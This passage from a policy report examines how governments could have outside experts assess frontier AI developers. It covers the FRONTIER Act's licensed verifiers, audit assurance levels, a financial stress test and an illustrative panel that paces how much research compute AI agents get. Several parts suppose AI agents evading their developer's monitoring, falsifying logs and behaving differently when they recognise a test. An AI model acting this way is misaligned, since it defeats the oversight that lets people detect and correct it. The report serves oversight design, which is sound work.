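California could do nothing to settle the dispute. Once the state had designated IVOs, the company might hire one to reassure its customers, but it would have good reason not to if it knew the claim was true.

### What the laws say about finances

None of these laws requires anyone to assess whether a developer can pay its debts or would survive a bad year. The EU panel's listed fields of expertise include model capabilities, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power, but not corporate finance. The Commission uses a company's turnover to calculate the maximum fine, and Illinois uses a company's revenue to decide whether the state's law applies. Neither figure shows what a company owes or how long its cash will last.

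Illinois's ownership rules come closest. Under the engrossed text, a large developer must file an ownership statement every year, starting in 2027. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so most large investors would not appear. These lists could help an auditor look for conflicts of interest, but they wouldn't show whether the developer could keep paying its safety staff if investors stopped funding it.

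## Proposals for panels on AI developers' risks, finances and pace

Most proposals for outside assessment of AI companies, like the laws already passed, concern the danger that a developer's models pose. A few would instead have experts advise a government on national policy. None discussed here would have outside experts examine a developer's finances or write a dated schedule for slowing down, although two bills in Congress would let an official order a slowdown.

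### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
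|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

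The annual auditor would check whether a developer had kept the promises in its safety framework, much as in Illinois. The IVO would judge whether the framework itself was good enough. A company that had kept vague promises could pass the audit and still get a bad report from the IVO.

IVOs would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff. They would report at least every six months, to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, as the Millstone assessors did. If a report arrived on 1 March, the company would have until 15 March to describe its repairs. The IVO would then have a week to judge whether the repairs were adequate, and the company would have to send that opinion to the department by 31 March. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

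Under the bill, government-convened panels would only advise the department on which IVOs to license and which licences to revoke. Each developer would hire its own licensed IVO. This is closer to Britain's skilled persons than to the Boeing panel, because a public authority approves the assessor but the firm chooses it.

The bill tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $10 billion and might cause $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of that damage is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model passes on a simple reading of the test. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected damage is $20 billion and it fails. Nobody has a reliable way to tell those two probabilities apart. A private verifier would also have to weigh customers' gains against other people's deaths. The methyl bromide committee made a similar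 political choice when it decided how much of their margins growers should give up.

The office that would license IVOs is another weak point. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a definition, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no budget for it. One critique makes a similar point in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A slow start would delay compulsory assessments, because very large developers don't need an IVO until a year after the office licenses the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the office issued that licence in December 2027, compulsory assessments would begin in December 2028.

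### From the June draft to the rewrite

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the two sponsors released for comment on 4 June, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 269-page draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department office now called CAISSI, would have certified the IVOs. Some in the industry objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

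The FRONTIER Act is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement and let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

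Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes the House will pass a summer AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The Russian newspaper describes a bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. This fits the June draft better than the FRONTIER Act, so it isn't clear which text the House would vote on.

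### Assurance levels and voluntary commitments

Two assessors can both report that they found no serious problem when one has read only what the company chose to show and the other has searched its records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
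- Level 2 involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

They think audits of frontier AI should start at level 1 and that the most advanced developers should aim to reach level 2 soon. Even at level 2, a company that tried to mislead its auditors might succeed.

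The levels can't make audits mandatory, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy and to decide which AI risks insurers must cover. They also want a body that inspects the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced that technology executives had signed an agreement he called "morally binding", according to Daily Sabah. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The agreement, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, points towards self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. BP also voluntarily promised to act on its panel's advice, but less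 than three years later OSHA accused it of leaving known hazards uncorrected.

A week before the White House announcement, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of models before release. They also called for assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to evaluate the risks. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada and Australia among the signatories, but the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories asked United Nations members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. Without the US and China, such a body would have no authority over most of the companies it was meant to check.

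In the US, a 2025 Senate bill would require frontier AI systems to undergo Energy Department testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's own programme would run the tests, so the bill relies more on government evaluators than on an outside panel.

### Commissions on national policy

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, wants Congress to set up a commission that would make its first report within six months. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes four questions for it:

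- What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it need to build?
- What are the duties of companies that develop or deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent?

None of these requires examining a particular company. The members would include congressional leaders, former officials, independent specialists, and representatives of the public and the private sector, including AI developers. Developers would therefore help design their own oversight, which makes this membership better suited to negotiating policy than to judging one firm.

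Baird's precedents include the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. She recalls that a Markle Foundation task force produced a blueprint for sharing intelligence in its first six months, and that the official commission took up its ideas over the next 20 months. Baird led the foundation at the time, so she isn't a neutral judge of the task force's success. The example suggests that a small group can produce a useful plan in six months, but that turning it into law takes much longer. Baird therefore doesn't want to wait for a commission before introducing compulsory reviewers inside companies and a government safety review.

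Her commission remains a proposal, and Congress may choose a committee of its own members instead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel to protect their own powers.

Trump said on 29 September that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee the AI sector, according to Daily Sabah. The committee's ability to check companies would depend on who sat on it, what records it could demand and whether it could publish without his approval.

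### Who would examine the finances?

The proposals on AI companies' finances start from the possibility of a crash. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer warns that the AI boom increasingly resembles a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. A government that had decided to refuse a rescue would still need to know whether a failing developer could keep its models secure and its agents under control.

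The FRONTIER Act doesn't address this question. It uses revenue and spending only to decide which duties apply, and a company must meet the thresholds for both to enter the top tier. A company with $4 billion in revenue and $40 billion in spending over three years would fall into the middle tier and wouldn't need an IVO. The strictest oversight could therefore exclude a developer that depends almost entirely on its investors.

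A financial panel could adapt the banks' stress test. Imagine a developer with $20 billion in cash, in a scenario where its revenue falls by 30% and investors provide nothing more:

- Revenue: $30 billion × 70% = $21 billion a year
- Unavoidable costs: $28 billion for computing power + $12 billion for everything else = $40 billion a year
- Annual shortfall: $40 billion − $21 billion = $19 billion
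- Time until the cash runs out: 20 ÷ 19 = 1.05 years, or just under 13 months

If its suppliers cut the computing bill by a quarter, the shortfall would drop to $12 billion and the cash would last 20 months. Some suppliers own shares in the developers, so they might accept a lower price to protect their investment. The panel would have to say which concessions it assumed, as the railway specialists did with freight rates in 1924.

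The government could then keep the safeguards running even if the company failed, while still letting shareholders lose everything. If guarding the models and monitoring the agents cost $500 million a year, the government could require the developer to put $1 billion in a separate fund, enough for two years. Germany did something similar when it took cash from its nuclear operators.

The main danger is that a published warning could cause the failure it predicts. Suppliers can demand payment in advance and investors can cancel planned funding, even though AI developers have no depositors who can withdraw their money overnight. A panel would therefore do better to report after the safety fund was in place, since Cyprus showed that it can be dangerous for people to learn of a shortfall before they know who will cover it.

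### Who would set the pace?

According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also called for evaluators inside companies and for global cooperation. Such coordination requires someone to decide when companies should slow down and what would allow them to speed up again.

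Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act come closest to a technical schedule. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a developer's training, release or in-house use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to include a timeline for compliance, the conditions for lifting the order, and any repairs that would remove the danger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding.

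Those conditions resemble the triggers in a technical schedule, but the Secretary would write them. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the agreement of that official or of an outside expert. The orders are also meant for emergencies at individual developers, so one company could have to stop for 90 days while its competitors carried on. The ozone schedule, by contrast, limited a whole industry.

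The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but it is still in committee.

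Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act covers in-house use. It would also make the Commerce Department's orders the only federal way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both.

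### The case for a government-convened panel

The argument for a panel has four premises:

- Developers hold information that a government needs in order to judge their risks.
- Outside experts can interpret that information.
- A government can keep those experts independent.
- The experts' findings can change what developers do.

Kalkar and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that developers hold most of the information an evaluation needs. But they also argue that risk depends on how people use a model. The same model might draft emails for one company and screen job applicants for another, and the second company knows details of the screening that the developer doesn't. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026) adds that dangers increasingly come from many models and agents working together, and that nobody can see these dangers by examining one model.

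These objections limit where the premise applies, but they don't refute it. A panel at a developer would learn little about unfair hiring, but the developer's computers hold the logs that would settle whether its own agents have been evading its monitoring.

The second premise is easier to challenge because test methods are immature. Kalkar and colleagues concede that much of the knowledge needed to design IVOs well does not exist yet. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, replies that a competitive market of verifiers will work better than rules fixed in law. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of setting technical standards in the statute.

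Their reply answers the concern about outdated rules, but it doesn't show that the verifiers' methods will be any good. Developers are the verifiers' customers under the bill, so competition would improve whatever developers pay for. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would revoke the licence of a verifier that had approved inadequate protection, but catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier might keep its licence for years. It would also be immune from most lawsuits if a catastrophe happened.

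Experts can already answer narrower questions, such as whether agents falsified their logs, how many planted attacks the company's monitors missed, and what managers did after an engineer warned them. The BP panel couldn't calculate the chance of an explosion, but its engineers found the trapped pressure at Whiting.

Rapid change is a separate problem, because the Boeing panel worked for almost a year and an AI developer might replace the model under examination several times in that period. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

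Brundage and colleagues would divide the work by how fast things change. Assessors would examine management and safety culture in depth at intervals, review a company again after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for the rest. Each finding would state the conditions under which it stops being valid. The FRONTIER Act similarly gives an IVO seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. A temporary panel is best suited to examining management and safety culture, and would need a permanent body to do the monitoring.

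Political control threatens the third premise. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, and the White House has said it will keep the review framework secret. De Mooy writes that the government also used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days that summer, without published criteria. A president could use a panel's reputation to justify such decisions, or appoint members who would approve them.

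De Mooy accepts that governments should review powerful models before release. She wants published criteria, a maximum review period, written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly statistics. If the period ended without a decision, she would let the company release the model unless the government invoked a defined legal power. This would prevent officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but it would also reward a company for answering questions slowly. The review period should therefore pause while reviewers wait for documents from the company.

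The FRONTIER Act meets some of these demands. Emergency orders would need written reasons and would expire, and the Secretary would have to justify them at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The president, who appoints the Secretary, would still have a lot of influence.

As for the fourth premise, Millstone's owner had a strong reason to act because its reactors stayed shut until it satisfied the regulator. A developer that defied an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could be fined up to $10 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion earns about $27 million a day, so the maximum fine would take more than a third of that. The ordinary maximum of $1 million a day would take less than 4%, and some companies might find that cheaper than complying.

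Rules this strong can also keep smaller firms out of the market. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, told the panel Keith covered that inconsistent requirements could be particularly costly for smaller businesses. Any fixed cost also takes up a larger share of a smaller firm's budget. A $10 million assessment is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $100 million one.

The FRONTIER Act's tiers deal with most of this problem, since only the largest companies would need an IVO. But the Commerce Department could only raise the thresholds. If training became so efficient that a small firm could build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the firm would have no duties under the Act. Paying for small firms' assessments with public money would be a better protection than exempting dangerous models.

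### An illustrative panel

The following design is an illustration with invented numbers. It combines features of the historical cases with parts of the current proposals.

Congress asks a panel to assess whether each very large developer would detect and stop its own AI agents if they tried to evade its controls, and whether it could keep paying for those safeguards for two years if investors withdrew. The panel also drafts a schedule for how quickly the company may hand its research over to AI agents. How much risk to accept is a political choice, so the Commerce Department decides whether to adopt the schedule and must publish its reasons.

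Congress sets the categories for the panel's 15 seats, and a scientific academy fills them. Four members evaluate AI models, three work in computer security, three in corporate finance and three in the safety of other hazardous industries. The other two represent the public. No member may have shares in a developer or in its major investors and competitors, or be bound by an agreement not to criticise a developer. Developers' current employees can give evidence but can't vote. Members serve fixed terms and publish any dissent with the evidence for it.

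A compulsory levy on five developers would fund the panel. Each would pay $12 million a year, making $60 million a year in all. The Treasury would collect two years' payments in advance, and the panel would choose its own contractors. Over three years, each company would pay $36 million, at most 0.36% of the AI spending that put it in the top tier.

Under the proposal, the panel can demand documents, models and private interviews with staff. The company keeps a copy of its agents' logs on a system the agents can't reach. The company may correct factual errors in a draft report, but the panel decides the final text and sends it to the company, Congress and the Commerce Department at the same time. Employees get a written list of what they may discuss, and the company can't punish them for discussing anything on it.

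Under the schedule, agents start by using 20% of the company's research computing power. Each increase has an earliest date and a test. Contractors plant attempts to evade the company's monitoring without telling the staff who run it.

| Step | Earliest date | Evidence required | Agents' share of research computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 March | The panel has the protected logs | 20% |
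| First increase | 1 June | Monitors catch at least 196 of 200 planted attempts | 30% |
| Second increase | 1 December | Monitors catch at least 495 of 500, and a second team gets a similar result | 50% |
| Automatic reduction | Any time | Agents evade monitoring for more than 24 hours | Back to the previous level within 72 hours, but never below 20% |

Suppose the monitors catch 190 of the 200 attempts in May. That is 95%, but with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be as low as 92%, so the share stays at 20%. The company repairs the monitoring, catches 197 in a new test in July and moves to 30% in August. In October, agents avoid monitoring for two days, and the share returns to 20% without the need for a meeting.

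A new model would invalidate the previous result, because its agents might evade the monitors in new ways. Even repeated tests could mislead, because planted attempts may be easier to spot than real ones and capable agents may behave differently if they recognise a test. The panel would therefore also search the logs for real attempts that the monitors had missed.

If the panel took more than 30 days to judge a completed test, the company could ask the Commerce Department to decide within another 30 days, and could then appeal to a court. The share wouldn't rise in the meantime. De Mooy's default would favour the company in this case, but an increase is harder to reverse than a delay if agents have already used the extra computing power to build a more capable successor.

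The same steps would have to apply to all five companies, or a company that failed its test would fall behind competitors that hadn't taken it. The steps couldn't apply to developers in China, so Congress would have to decide whether slower progress at home was worth the advantage it would give them. The panel could help by estimating how many months each step would take.
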